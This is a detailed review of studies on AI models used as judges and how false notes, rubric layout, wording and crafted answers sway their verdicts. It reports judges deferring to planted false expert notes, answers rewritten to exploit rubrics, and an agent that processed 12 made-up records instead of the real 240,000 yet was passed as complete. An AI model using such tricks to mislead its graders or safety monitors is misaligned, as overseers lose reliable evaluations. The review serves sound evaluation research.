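Brown and colleagues tested judges that could find the evidence themselves. In one case, an AI agent had copied 200 customer records into a database. Without a note, the judge confirmed all 200 were there and passed the work with 99% confidence. When given a false note that an expert had found the work unsuccessful, it ran similar checks and concluded that the evidence strongly indicated success. It then wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment" and failed the work.

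The table shows the harmful flip rate for each judge, meaning the share of its correct verdicts that became wrong with the note:

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3 235B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases (AJ-Bench Postgres) | 48% | 26% | 77% | 48% |
| Files and folders (AJ-Bench Filesystem) | 40% | 10% | 57% | 29% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 39% | 18% | 33% | 14% |
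| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 37% | 3% | 12% | 36% |
| Claims on the open web (AJ-Bench Deep Search) | 36% | 27% | 14% | 6% |
| Average | 40% | 17% | 39% | 27% |

According to the abstract, the note overturned "up to 40%" of correct verdicts. That figure matches the average for Opus 4.7, but the highest single rate is 77% (36 of 47 verdicts). Without notes, Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the four judges, at 76.3%. If every correct verdict were paired with a false note and no wrong verdict with a true one, its accuracy would fall to 47.0%, the lowest of the four. Sonnet 4.6's accuracy would fall only from 74.7% to 66.8%.

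Some of the flips would have happened without a note. Brown and colleagues counted only verdicts that were correct the first time, and some of these were correct by luck and would change on any repeat. Taking the majority of three runs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Chance can't explain rates of 40%, but it could account for much of Sonnet 4.6's 3% rate.

Notes that work had failed usually overturned a larger share of the relevant correct verdicts than notes that it had succeeded. On the database tasks, failure notes overturned 61% and success notes 34%. Software repairs were the exception, with 21% overturned by failure notes and 36% by success notes.

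### Whether verifiable tasks are safer

Brown and colleagues suggest that judges are less influenced by the note when they can verify the work more directly, as with software repairs that have executable tests. They did not measure how verifiable the tasks were, and they call the idea a qualitative interpretation in their appendix.

The flip rates poorly fit the idea that judges flip more often when evidence is less direct or harder to reach. Brown and colleagues say this may be true of evidence for claims on the open web, yet the average rate across the four judges was 21% for those claims and 22% for software repairs. The rate was highest, at 50%, for databases that the judge could query. GPT-OSS-120B flipped six times as often on software repairs as on web claims.

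The tasks differ in too many ways for this to disprove the suggestion. Sonnet 4.6 also produced the software repairs and command-line work itself, so its low flip rates there may partly reflect self-preference. A better test would have the judge grade the same tasks twice, with a decisive check, such as the test suite, available in only one of the two rounds.

### Which parts of the note matter

To find out what made the note persuasive, Brown and colleagues gave the judge, Sonnet 4.6, records of failed work and a checklist of seven or nine kinds of error to mark as present or absent. The note claimed that all of them were present. The researchers measured its effect as the number of extra boxes the judge ticked with the note, divided by the number it left unticked without it. If the judge ticked 2 of 12 boxes without the note and 8 with it, the effect would be 6/10 = 60%.

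| What varied | Wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | An expert's review found these errors | 65% |
| | An expert flagged these errors, which should be verified | 22% |
| Authority | Domain expert | 80% |
| | No source given | 62% |
| | Automated checker | 54% |
| | Another LLM judge | 38% |
| Confidence | "Definitely" | 62% |
| | "Likely" | 41% |
| | "Possibly" | 22% |

Telling the judge that the errors were present had about three times the effect of asking it to check for them. A note that named an authority but made no claim had about the same effect as a placebo of equal length.

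The order of the sources is less certain. Two notes that attributed the same claim to a domain expert, in slightly different words, had effects of 65% and 80%, a larger gap than some of those between sources. The experiment also had no answer key for the kinds of error, so a tick added because of the note was not necessarily wrong.

A claim that a check has already been completed can also mislead a model without tools. In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026), two models looked for signs of poor design in code. Without a misleading claim, Llama 3.1 found half of the overly long methods. When the prompt stated that the code had already passed an automated analysis, both models reported almost no problems, although a method's length is visible in the code.

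### How the verdict goes wrong

Brown and colleagues had three models compare each harmful flip with the same judge's run without the note and assign it to one of three types:

- **Over-trust:** the judge reached the correct conclusion, then changed its verdict to match the note.
- **Hallucination:** the judge invented evidence or a requirement. In one case, it failed working text-editing macros because they were not "meaningful", which the task had never required.
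- **Under-investigation:** the judge stopped too early. An agent had analysed 12 made-up employee records instead of about 240,000 real ones. Without the note, the judge found the real tables and scored the work 25 out of 100. Told that the work was complete, it never queried them and gave a 95.

Over-trust accounted for 67% and 75% of the harmful flips by the two Claude judges. The two open-weight judges' failures were spread more evenly over the three types.

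Over-trust can be hard to distinguish from a reasonable change of mind. One task required an agent to identify five musical instruments correctly. The agent called an erhu a "huqin", the name of the family it belongs to. Two of three runs accepted this without the note, but all three rejected it with the note. The task had an official answer, but the requirement to "correctly identify" the instruments left unclear whether the family name was enough. The note therefore shifted the verdict on a borderline item, as the threshold model would predict.

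According to the classifying models' labels, judges also hallucinated evidence more often on the objective question of whether a task had succeeded than on graded questions about quality, but a human check casts doubt on this. Three people labelled 97 flips on the objective question. Their majority verdict was over-trust for 73% and hallucination for only 9 flips (9%), whereas the models had labelled 26 as hallucination.

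If over-trust is the main problem, more investigation may not help. The two Claude judges flipped more often on runs where they took more steps, although difficult cases probably required more steps.

### Warnings and their cost

Brown and colleagues tested four remedies on Sonnet 4.6. Each had to reduce harmful flips without losing too many helpful flips, where the note corrects a wrong verdict.

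| Remedy | Harmful flips | Helpful flips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts | 5% | 12% |
| Page of advice drawn from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Requirement to cite evidence for each criterion | 16% | 19% |
| Second pass that overturns unsupported failures | 16% | 29% |

The one-line warning worked best, but it was written for this kind of cue and might work less well against others. Requiring evidence barely reduced harmful flips, perhaps because a judge that relies too much on a note already has the evidence.

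Brown and colleagues emphasise that the remedies reduced helpful flips by a larger margin than harmful ones. The warning did so in percentage points (18 against 13), but it removed a larger share of the harmful flips (72%) than of the helpful ones (60%). The lost corrections were also not all valuable, since across the four judges only about a third of helpful flips came from better investigation, and in others the judge deferred to a note that happened to be right.

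Whether the warning helps depends on how often the notes are right. Suppose 100 notes contradict the judge and 75 of them are wrong. Without the warning, the judge loses 13.5 correct verdicts and gains 7.5, for a net loss of 6. With it, the judge loses 3.75 and gains 3, for a net loss of 0.75. At these flip rates, the warning improves accuracy as long as fewer than about 42% of the contradicting notes are right. A pipeline with reliable reviewers could exceed that share, in which case the warning would reduce accuracy.

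## Cues introduced by the rubric itself

False notes and source labels come from outside the rubric, but the rubric can also introduce cues, because some features of its text have nothing to do with the standard. For example, the five-level ibuprofen scale could list its levels from 5 to 1 or from 1 to 5 without changing what any score means. If the order changes the verdict anyway, it is an implicit cue, and a longer rubric leaves room for more cues like it.

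### Verdicts predicted without the answer

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how well a criterion's wording predicts the verdict. Four small models responded to HealthBench's conversations, and Qwen2.5-7B judged whether the responses met each criterion. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict these verdicts from the text of the criterion alone, holding out a fifth of the roughly 43,000 criteria for testing.

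Plain accuracy is a poor measure here because one verdict was much more common than the other. On answers by Google's Gemma 7B, the classifier was right 82.6% of the time, but always guessing the more common verdict would have been right 89.4% of the time. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on "met" and "not met" verdicts, so a constant guess scores 50%. The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, depending on which model wrote the answers. Bagaria and colleagues report a similar pattern on ResearchRubrics, a benchmark of research questions.

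The exact figures need checking. For each of the four models and five measures, the paper reports the same value to three decimal places in cross-validation and in a separate held-out test, which is very unlikely for two independent tests.

Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the rubric's wording. Few chatbots would present ibuprofen and a blood thinner as a safe combination, so "not met" is a good guess for an item that penalizes doing so, even without reading the reply. HealthBench includes penalty items like this, as well as items that ask for details most answers lack. Training the same classifier on doctors' verdicts would be a useful comparison. If the wording predicted those equally well, the pattern would come from the tasks rather than the judge.

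Bagaria and colleagues tried to rule out difficulty with two reversal tests. In the first, another model wrote two answers for each criterion, one meant to meet it and one meant to violate it. The judge returned the expected verdicts for 37.7% of 493 pairs, only somewhat better than the 25% expected by chance. It got both answers wrong in 17.8% of pairs and gave both the same verdict in 44.4%. Errors from a judge this weak are weak evidence about stronger judges.

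The second test kept the answer and reversed the criterion. The verdict reversed for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama 3.1 8B's. But an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, a reply that never mentions bleeding states neither that the combination raises the risk nor that the risk stays the same. In 82.4% of the Gemma cases, the judge returned "not met" both times, and many of those verdicts may have been correct. The study therefore shows a link between wording and verdict for one small judge, but it doesn't establish that the wording caused the verdict.

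### The order of scores and criteria

Layout is easier to test because an experimenter can change it without changing the standard. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight judges score texts on a five-point scale with a description of each score. Each judge scored every text with the descriptions in ten orders, so that each score appeared twice in each position. A judge unaffected by position would pick each position 20% of the time.

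On news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B picked the first option 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. Gemma 3 27B leaned the other way, with 11.5% for the first and 31.4% for the last, while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. No single order would therefore be neutral for every judge. For most of the judges, the bias was weaker on scales with three or five options than on scales with two or nine. (The two-option scale kept two of the original score descriptions, so it was not the same as a yes-or-no criterion.)

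The order of the criteria also affected the scores when one prompt asked for several. Xu and colleagues moved each criterion through every position in the list and compared its average score at each position. The gap between the highest and lowest averages was typically 0.2 to 0.5 points on the five-point scale, and the largest was 0.80, for Qwen3.5-9B on news summaries. Sending each criterion in a separate request, as Autorubric does, avoids this problem.

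These shifts can change which answer wins. Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt, once by scores from the usual order and once by scores averaged over ten orders. A different answer came first on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Position bias may not explain all of these changes, since the winner changed on 21% to 38% of prompts even with GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge. Averaging would also break the ties that whole-number scores often produce.

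Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect on the bias, and writing the scale as prose made the bias about 20% stronger. Adding a worked example at each end of the scale reduced it by about a third. Averaging over different orders cancels the bias. Three orders gave 70% of the improvement in agreement with humans that ten orders gave, while repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%.

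### Labels and reference scores

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, also varied the labels of the scores. The table shows how well two of their five judges' scores correlated with human scores on 2,780 responses from BiGGen Bench, a general test of language models:

| Scale in the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, 1 to 5 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
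| Numbers, 5 to 1 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Numbers, random order | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Letters, E to A | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Roman numerals, i to v | 0.58 | 0.48 |

The differences are small here, but Qwen3-8B was less stable on 320 chatbot responses from Vicuna Bench, where the correlation between its scores and GPT-4.1's fell from 0.66 to 0.51 when the descriptions were in random order. A shift in scores can also leave the correlation unchanged, as it would if a new label made a judge add one point to every score.

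A score attached to a reference answer had a clearer effect. Li, Dou and colleagues gave judges an example answer together with its score. When that score was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen3 judges tended to give the answer they were grading a similar score. In the ibuprofen case, an example reply with a score of 2 could lower the scores of better replies towards 2.

A reference answer worth a 5 didn't pull scores in this way, and it generally gave the best agreement with people. But the 5-point answers came with the dataset, whereas GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote the lower-scoring ones, which may partly explain the difference. The worked examples that helped in Xu and colleagues' experiment came in pairs from opposite ends of the scale, which may have kept either score from becoming the default.

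### Rubrics and altered answers

A rubric's content can also mislead a judge by directing its attention to features that a weak answer can imitate. *Curse of Knowledge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,056 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair known to be better. Six judges scored the answers with and without a rubric written by a language model. GPT-4o-mini then rewrote the weaker answers to exploit the rubric, with instructions to preserve their meaning, and the judges scored the pairs again.

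This is a crossed design like the one for vague and specific criteria, but it compares a rubric with no rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the better answer, with ties counting as half:

| Judge | Ordinary, no rubric | Ordinary, rubric | Altered, no rubric | Altered, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.1% | 66.9% | 65.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.2% | 69.8% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
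| GPT-4o-mini | 67.5% | 70.8% | 63.6% | 63.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 68.6% | 70.3% | 68.7% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3% | 72.7% | 71.5% | 69.3% |
| o4-mini | 73.6% | 74.2% | 71.3% | 71.1% |

The rubric raised accuracy for five of the six judges on ordinary pairs and lowered it for all six on altered ones. The alterations reduced accuracy by an average of 1.9 points without the rubric and 3.9 points with it. If they had only made the weaker answers better, accuracy should have fallen about as much without the rubric, so most of the extra loss probably came from the rubric.

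Many of the differences are tiny. GPT-4o-mini's loss on altered pairs is about one pair in 1,056. DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.4 points from the rubric on ordinary pairs and lost 2.2 on altered ones. If those estimates are right, the rubric would lower DeepSeek-R1's overall accuracy once more than about 15% of pairs were altered. For GPT-4o-mini, the rubric would help unless nearly all pairs were altered.

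Reference answers produced the same reversal, which was sometimes larger. A reference raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 4.7 points on ordinary pairs and lowered it by 1.7 points on pairs altered to resemble the reference. It raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 0.6 points on ordinary pairs and lowered it by 4.5 points on the altered ones.

### Loopholes and entanglement

Li, Wang and colleagues describe two ways in which a rubric can mislead a judge. Criteria-loophole bias means that the judge overlooks a quality because the rubric doesn't mention it, even though it might have noticed the quality without a rubric. The ibuprofen rubric has no item on what to do after taking a tablet, so a judge may ignore bad advice on that point. (A model in training can learn to exploit the same gap.)

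Criteria-entanglement bias is a halo effect in which the judge gives similar scores on separate criteria, so a strong performance on one hides a weakness on another. For example, a reply that explains the bleeding risk well might also get credit for advising the reader to consult a doctor, even if it never gives that advice.

To measure both biases, the researchers altered pieces of creative writing to exploit one bias at a time. They counted an alteration as successful if the judge's score rose by at least half a point. Rises of this size also occurred in a baseline without alterations:

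| Judge | Unaltered | Loophole | Entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 15% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15% | 27% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 15% | 22% |
| QwQ-32B | 19% | 29% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8% | 18% | 34% |

Relative to the baseline, loophole alterations raised the success rate by 8 to 12 points and entanglement alterations by 14 to 26.

In role-play dialogues, the rate stayed within 2 points of the baseline for the three judges without a reasoning mode, but rose by 15 points for QwQ-32B and 12 for DeepSeek-R1, the two reasoning models. Li, Wang and colleagues call the loophole effect negligible and credit the scoring method, which deducts points for precisely defined faults. The comparison is weak evidence that precise deductions close loopholes, because the kind of writing differed as well as the scoring method.

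The role-play dialogues also showed a limit on how much of a long rubric a judge can apply at once. Some dialogues contained as many as 20 separate faults, but a judge that assessed all the criteria together never reported more than about 15. Assessing one criterion at a time removed this ceiling, but the judge then reported one or two faults even in dialogues that had none.

### Rewording a safety policy

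Weng and colleagues varied the wording of the standard, which the studies of layout had kept fixed. They changed a safety policy in three ways that preserved its meaning: restructuring sentences, substituting synonyms, and moving exceptions from the middle to a section at the front. Three people checked that the rewrites kept the same scope, exceptions and burden of proof, among other things.

The judges then applied each version to the same records of AI agents' actions. The table shows the share of verdicts that changed, minus the share that changed when the judge simply reran the original prompt:

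| Judge | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exceptions first | Changed on plain rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.3% | −0.6% | 2.7% | 6.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 1.1% | 6.4% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.4% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | −1.5% | −0.8% | 6.3% |

Moving the exceptions had the largest effect on three of the five judges. Gemini 3 Flash changed more verdicts when the sentence structure changed, and the paper's headline figure of "up to 9.1%" leaves out its rate of 10.4%.

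As a control, Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, and all but one of the 516 changes went from unsafe to safe, so the judges did respond to the policy's meaning. The paper concludes that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength", but its figures contradict this, since the excess averaged over the three rewrites was at most 7.6%.

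The rewrites also changed verdicts on clear cases, where a strict and a lenient human label agreed. For the four smaller judges, the excess on these cases was 2.7% to 6.5%. But a changed verdict is not necessarily worse. In one example, an agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request, and the judge labeled the refusal unsafe on every run with the original policy. With the exceptions moved to the front, the judge labeled it safe, which looks correct.

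GPT-5.6 Sol, the one frontier model, showed no excess changes. Weng and colleagues still call it fragile because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases under rewrites that preserved the meaning. That is about the share that random variation between runs would produce if changes fell evenly over cases and rewrites. Half of the cases sampled for this analysis were clear, and three of the five rewrites preserved the meaning (the other two softened the policy or altered its emphasis), so the expected share is 1/2 × 3/5 = 30%. A well-calibrated judge should, however, vary less on clear cases than on ambiguous ones.

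Different judges mostly changed their verdicts on different cases, so a panel could outvote some of these errors. But a test on one policy doesn't show how a judge will handle another. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the four smaller judges to rewrites of the first policy and the most sensitive to rewrites of a second. A benchmark score also isn't enough to approve a revised rubric. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that rubric edits can shift a judge's preferences on other tasks while ordinary benchmark checks look normal.

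## Whether more detail improves agreement with people

A clearer rubric can make judges agree more with one another without making them agree more with the people whose standard they should be applying. Suppose five judges split over whether "bruise more easily" states the bleeding risk, and an editor settles it by adding "a mention of bruising counts". All five now return "met", but they are wrong if the doctors behind the rubric wanted patients to hear about bleeding in the stomach.

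Agreement among judges measures consistency, but it doesn't show whether their verdicts reflect the quality the rubric's author cares about, which is called validity. Researchers usually estimate validity by comparing judges with human raters, though raters can misapply a standard too.

Human marking has the same problem. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes agreement among raters rising by up to 30% after the wording was made more concrete, such as by asking for "two supporting details". But Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) found that a typical grid-shaped rubric in a large testing programme produced something like a halo effect in the marks for narrative writing. Markers who give every row a similar score will look consistent even though the rows no longer measure separate qualities.

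### Clarifying the clauses that judges dispute

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether fixing the parts of a rubric that judges dispute also improves agreement with people. Their procedure splits each rubric into short sub-criteria, which five judges apply to a fifth of the material. It then selects the sub-criteria with the most disagreement, up to half of the total and at most five. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, reads the items the judges disagreed on and their reasons, then rewrites each selected sub-criterion once. Where possible, the procedure also attaches examples of a pass and a fail.

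Human ratings play no part in any of this. Even the examples come from items on which all five judges agreed.

The judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They scored the remaining material from three benchmarks that already had human ratings: SummEval (news summaries), HealthBench and USR Topical-Chat (replies in conversations). Each judge worked with six versions of the rubric:

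- the original
- a published grading prompt for the same kind of task
- a single rewrite by the editor, without information about disagreements
- the original split into a list of sub-criteria
- the list with the disputed clauses clarified
- the list with the same number of other clauses, chosen at random, clarified in the same way

The version with randomly chosen clauses is the control. Without it, any gain might come from editing in general.

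The table gives the main results, with 95% intervals in brackets. The figures for agreement among judges are Krippendorff's alpha. For agreement with people, Han and Kim used a different statistic on each benchmark, so those figures can't be compared between rows.

| Benchmark | Judges' agreement, clarified minus original | Human agreement, clarified minus original | Judges' agreement, clarified minus control |
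|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) |

Han and Kim decided in advance to count a change in alpha only if it was at least 0.05 and its interval excluded zero. The clarified SummEval rubric met both conditions when compared with either the original or the control, so the choice of clauses mattered. Agreement with the experts started at 0.50 and did not detectably change. The upper end of the interval for that change was a gain of about 0.02.

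No change on HealthBench or USR met the criterion. Human agreement fell on HealthBench, with an interval below zero, but the fall was not significant after correction for the nine comparisons (*p* = 0.155). The edits covered only five of HealthBench's 34 criteria, and those five applied to 15% of the items, so even a useful edit would have had little effect on the overall figures.

The SummEval results for all six versions show how much the two kinds of agreement can differ. Kendall's tau measures agreement with the human experts here. It is 1 if the judges and experts rank the summaries identically and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

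| SummEval rubric | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| Published prompt | 0.541 | 0.506 |
| Single rewrite | 0.570 | 0.501 |
| List | 0.556 | 0.480 |
| List, disputed clauses clarified | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| List, other clauses clarified | 0.572 | 0.516 |

The rubric with the highest agreement among judges ranks fifth of six for agreement with experts, and the control ranks first. The difference between the two is 0.022, with an interval that only just includes zero. The control is also slightly ahead on HealthBench and USR, but again the difference is not clear.

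One possible reason is that more of the control's edited clauses came with examples (16 of 23, compared with 12 of the 23 disputed clauses). Splitting the rubric into a list also seems to have lowered agreement with experts by about 0.02, although this could be chance. Compared with the list alone, both kinds of clarification raised agreement slightly. Agreement may therefore have stayed about the same as with the original rubric because a small loss from the format offset a small gain from the clearer wording.

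Han and Kim's explanation is that the editor could not know which reading the experts held. If it chose their reading for some clauses and a different one for others, the judges would converge with each other either way, but the effects on human agreement could cancel out. Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw the same danger in tightening a principle until judges stop disagreeing about it.

Three of the judges and the editor are Claude models, which might interpret a clause the same way. But on SummEval, agreement also rose among the three small judges, which came from three different companies, so the gain was not limited to one model family.

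While checking their set-up, Han and Kim also found a case where judges agreed on an error. One HealthBench criterion passes a response only if it doesn't ask the user for more context. They tested it on a response that was only a question to the user, and both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna passed the response. Haiku's explanation correctly stated that the response should fail, but the double negative had apparently led the model to return the wrong value.

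### Examples and added requirements

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared human scores with those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B while changing the models' copy of the rubric. They report that adding representative examples, adding context and reducing position bias raised agreement with people, while more complex rubrics tended to lower it.

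The effect of adding detail depended on the judge. For one set of argumentative essays, researchers first sent each criterion in a separate request, then added background information and three scored examples. Averaged over five criteria, GPT-4o's agreement with people rose from 0.45 to 0.54 (Kendall's tau), while Llama's fell from 0.54 to 0.52, with significant falls on three criteria. Because the background information and examples were added together, these results can't show which of them helped.

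In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of examples separately. They wrote rubrics for 101 research questions, with 2,593 criteria in total, and compared judges' verdicts on AI-written reports with those of nine human annotators. They measured agreement with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict. The F1 score for "met", for example, combines the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that the annotators also gave with the share of the annotators' "met" verdicts that the judge also gave.

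Adding a few short examples after each criterion raised macro F1 by 1.2 to 2.8 points out of 100 with two possible verdicts, and by 2.5 to 3.6 points with three. But when a language model expanded the criteria with its own qualifiers and examples, macro F1 for two verdicts fell from 72–76 to 51–56. Random guessing would score 50 if the two verdicts were equally common.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the collapse to changes in meaning and emphasis. In the ibuprofen rubric, for example, a model might expand "names a safer painkiller" into "names a safer painkiller, gives a suitable dose and explains why it is safer". The reply that mentions paracetamol meets the original criterion but fails the more specific one, which tests for things the human raters never looked for.

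Han and Kim's single rewrite did no such damage and changed agreement with people by less than 0.01 on every benchmark. The results may differ because their instructions forbade the editor to add new requirements, but the two studies also used different judges and tasks.

### Two verdicts or three

Sharma and colleagues also compared rubrics with two and three levels. Judges and annotators marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. For the two-level version, the researchers merged "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied". Macro F1 was between 72 and 76 with two levels and between 53 and 57 with three. The researchers conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the scores more informative.

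These figures are not directly comparable. Random guessing scores about 50 with two equally common verdicts but only 33 with three. Merging "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied" also hides disagreements. Suppose annotators mark 30 criteria as satisfied, 30 as partially satisfied and 30 as not satisfied. A judge matches them on all the satisfied criteria but confuses "partially" with "not" on half of each other group. The F1 scores are 100, 50 and 50, so macro F1 is 67. After merging, the same verdicts give a macro F1 of 100.

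A fair test would collect two-level and three-level verdicts from separate groups of annotators and judges, then compare how well each set predicts a separate measure, such as experts' overall ranking of the reports. In this study, the three research systems ranked in the same order with or without partial credit.

### Splitting and rewriting expert rubrics

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, compared more elaborate ways to use a rubric. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested five methods:

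- **Single rubric:** the judge receives the experts' rubric in one prompt.
- **List of items:** the judge checks each item on the experts' list in a separate request.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model turns a general rubric into weighted sub-criteria.
- **Metaprompting:** a model rewrites the rubric with more rules and examples.
- **Prompt optimisation:** software called DSPy adjusts the prompt to reduce errors on machine-written practice answers.

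The table shows the average gap between the judge's score and the experts' score as a percentage of the scale, averaged here over five judges. The "split" column uses criteria decomposition for the first two benchmarks and lists of items for the other two.

| Benchmark | Single rubric | Split | Metaprompting | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays (PERSUADE) | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.5% | 25.8% |
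| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 11.9% | 25.7% | 45.4% | 20.5% |
| Biology answers (BioTAQ) | 16.8% | 14.6% | 18.2% | 21.5% |
| DNA-ordering tasks (TwistDNA) | 5.8% | 9.2% | 11.7% | 19.0% |

The single rubric had the lowest average error on three of the four benchmarks. Dev and colleagues' headline result, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, comes from comparing the single-rubric judges with weaker models that used the same kind of prompt, so it measures the benefit of a better model rather than a simpler method.

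The single rubric was simpler but still detailed. It described every score on the scale, and for the biology answers it listed up to 22 items. It was also the experts' own rubric, so a model that rewrites it can easily move the judge away from the standard the experts used for their scores.

Some of the largest errors probably come from prompts that failed. Four judges had the same error, 18.8%, on TwistDNA with the DSPy prompt, and four had errors of 43.6% or 43.7% on HarmBench with metaprompting. Such close matches would be surprising unless the judges were giving nearly every answer the same score. These results are weak evidence about the effect of extra detail in general.

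Splitting a long list may still help a weaker judge. On the biology answers, separate requests cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%, while GPT-4.1's rose from 12.0% to 14.4%. Only 48 answers were available, so the increase for GPT-4.1 could be due to chance.

### Short and long rubrics for essays

Graders can score an essay holistically, with one mark overall, or analytically, with a mark for each trait, such as organisation or grammar. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) tested short and long prompts for both methods. The short prompt gave only the scale and any trait names, and the long one added the full rubric.

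The table shows agreement with human scores for the short prompt and the long one. The measure is quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size.

| Judge | One overall score (ASAP 2.0) | Six traits (ELLIPSE) | Three traits (DREsS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 → 0.60 | 0.32 → 0.24 | 0.41 → 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.50 → 0.59 | 0.20 → 0.21 | 0.37 → 0.34 |
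| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 → 0.46 | 0.18 → 0.17 | 0.27 → 0.22 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.12 → 0.30 | 0.07 → 0.10 | 0.09 → 0.07 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.12 → 0.10 |

The full rubric raised every judge's agreement with people on overall scores and lowered it on DREsS. On ELLIPSE, it lowered agreement for two judges, raised it for two and made no difference for one. The short prompt's advantage in analytic scoring is therefore less general than Kucia and colleagues suggest in their summary.

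They propose that descriptions of several traits interfere with one another, but the datasets also differ in their writers, scales and rubrics. Part of the change was in how strictly the model graded. With the full rubric, Llama 3.1 70B's overall scores went from 0.39 points below the human average to 0.05 below, and exact matches rose from 17% to 47%. On ELLIPSE, the full rubric took the model from 0.66 points too harsh to 0.83.

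*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025), an older experiment, separated the effect of naming a criterion from the effect of defining it. Six models from the GPT-4 generation rated texts from eight datasets. Averaged over the models, the correlation with human ratings was 0.30 when the prompt asked only for a rating of quality, 0.34 when it named a criterion such as coherence, and 0.36 when it also defined the criterion and each score. For GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest of the six, adding the definitions raised the correlation only from 0.468 to 0.469.

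The definitions helped more with unusual criteria. On a set of stories that people had rated for qualities such as surprise, the average correlation rose from 0.26 with the criterion's name alone to 0.32 with the full rubric. Most models can presumably judge fluency without a definition, but they are less likely to interpret surprise the way a particular group of raters does.

The same study shows that agreement with people doesn't prove that a judge applied the rubric. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model and uses no grading instructions. On criteria of textual quality such as fluency, it still correlated with human ratings at 0.51, compared with 0.44 for verdicts from prompted judges.

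### Objective and subjective criteria

Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, found that models applying human rubrics agreed least with people on factual material. Correlations with human scores were about 0.8 to 0.9 on conversations and responses to instructions, about 0.5 on news summaries and below 0.3 on biomedical summaries. Whether a summary reports a trial correctly is an objective question, but a judge without the relevant knowledge can't answer it, and a better definition of "accurate" would not supply that knowledge.

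A more capable judge can improve agreement with people. When Murugadoss and colleagues had models rate the logical correctness of solutions, GPT-4 Turbo's ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with people's, compared with 0.34 for Llama 3 70B's.

With the short prompt on ELLIPSE, Llama 3.1 70B had a kappa of only 0.20 for grammar, compared with 0.57 for cohesion, even though grammar also seems objective. It scored grammar about one point lower than people did on a five-point scale. Even if the number of errors in an essay is a matter of fact, deciding how much they should count against someone who is learning English takes judgment. Kucia and colleagues suggest that human raters forgive errors when the meaning is clear, and that the prompts should perhaps have described the writers, but they did not test such a prompt.

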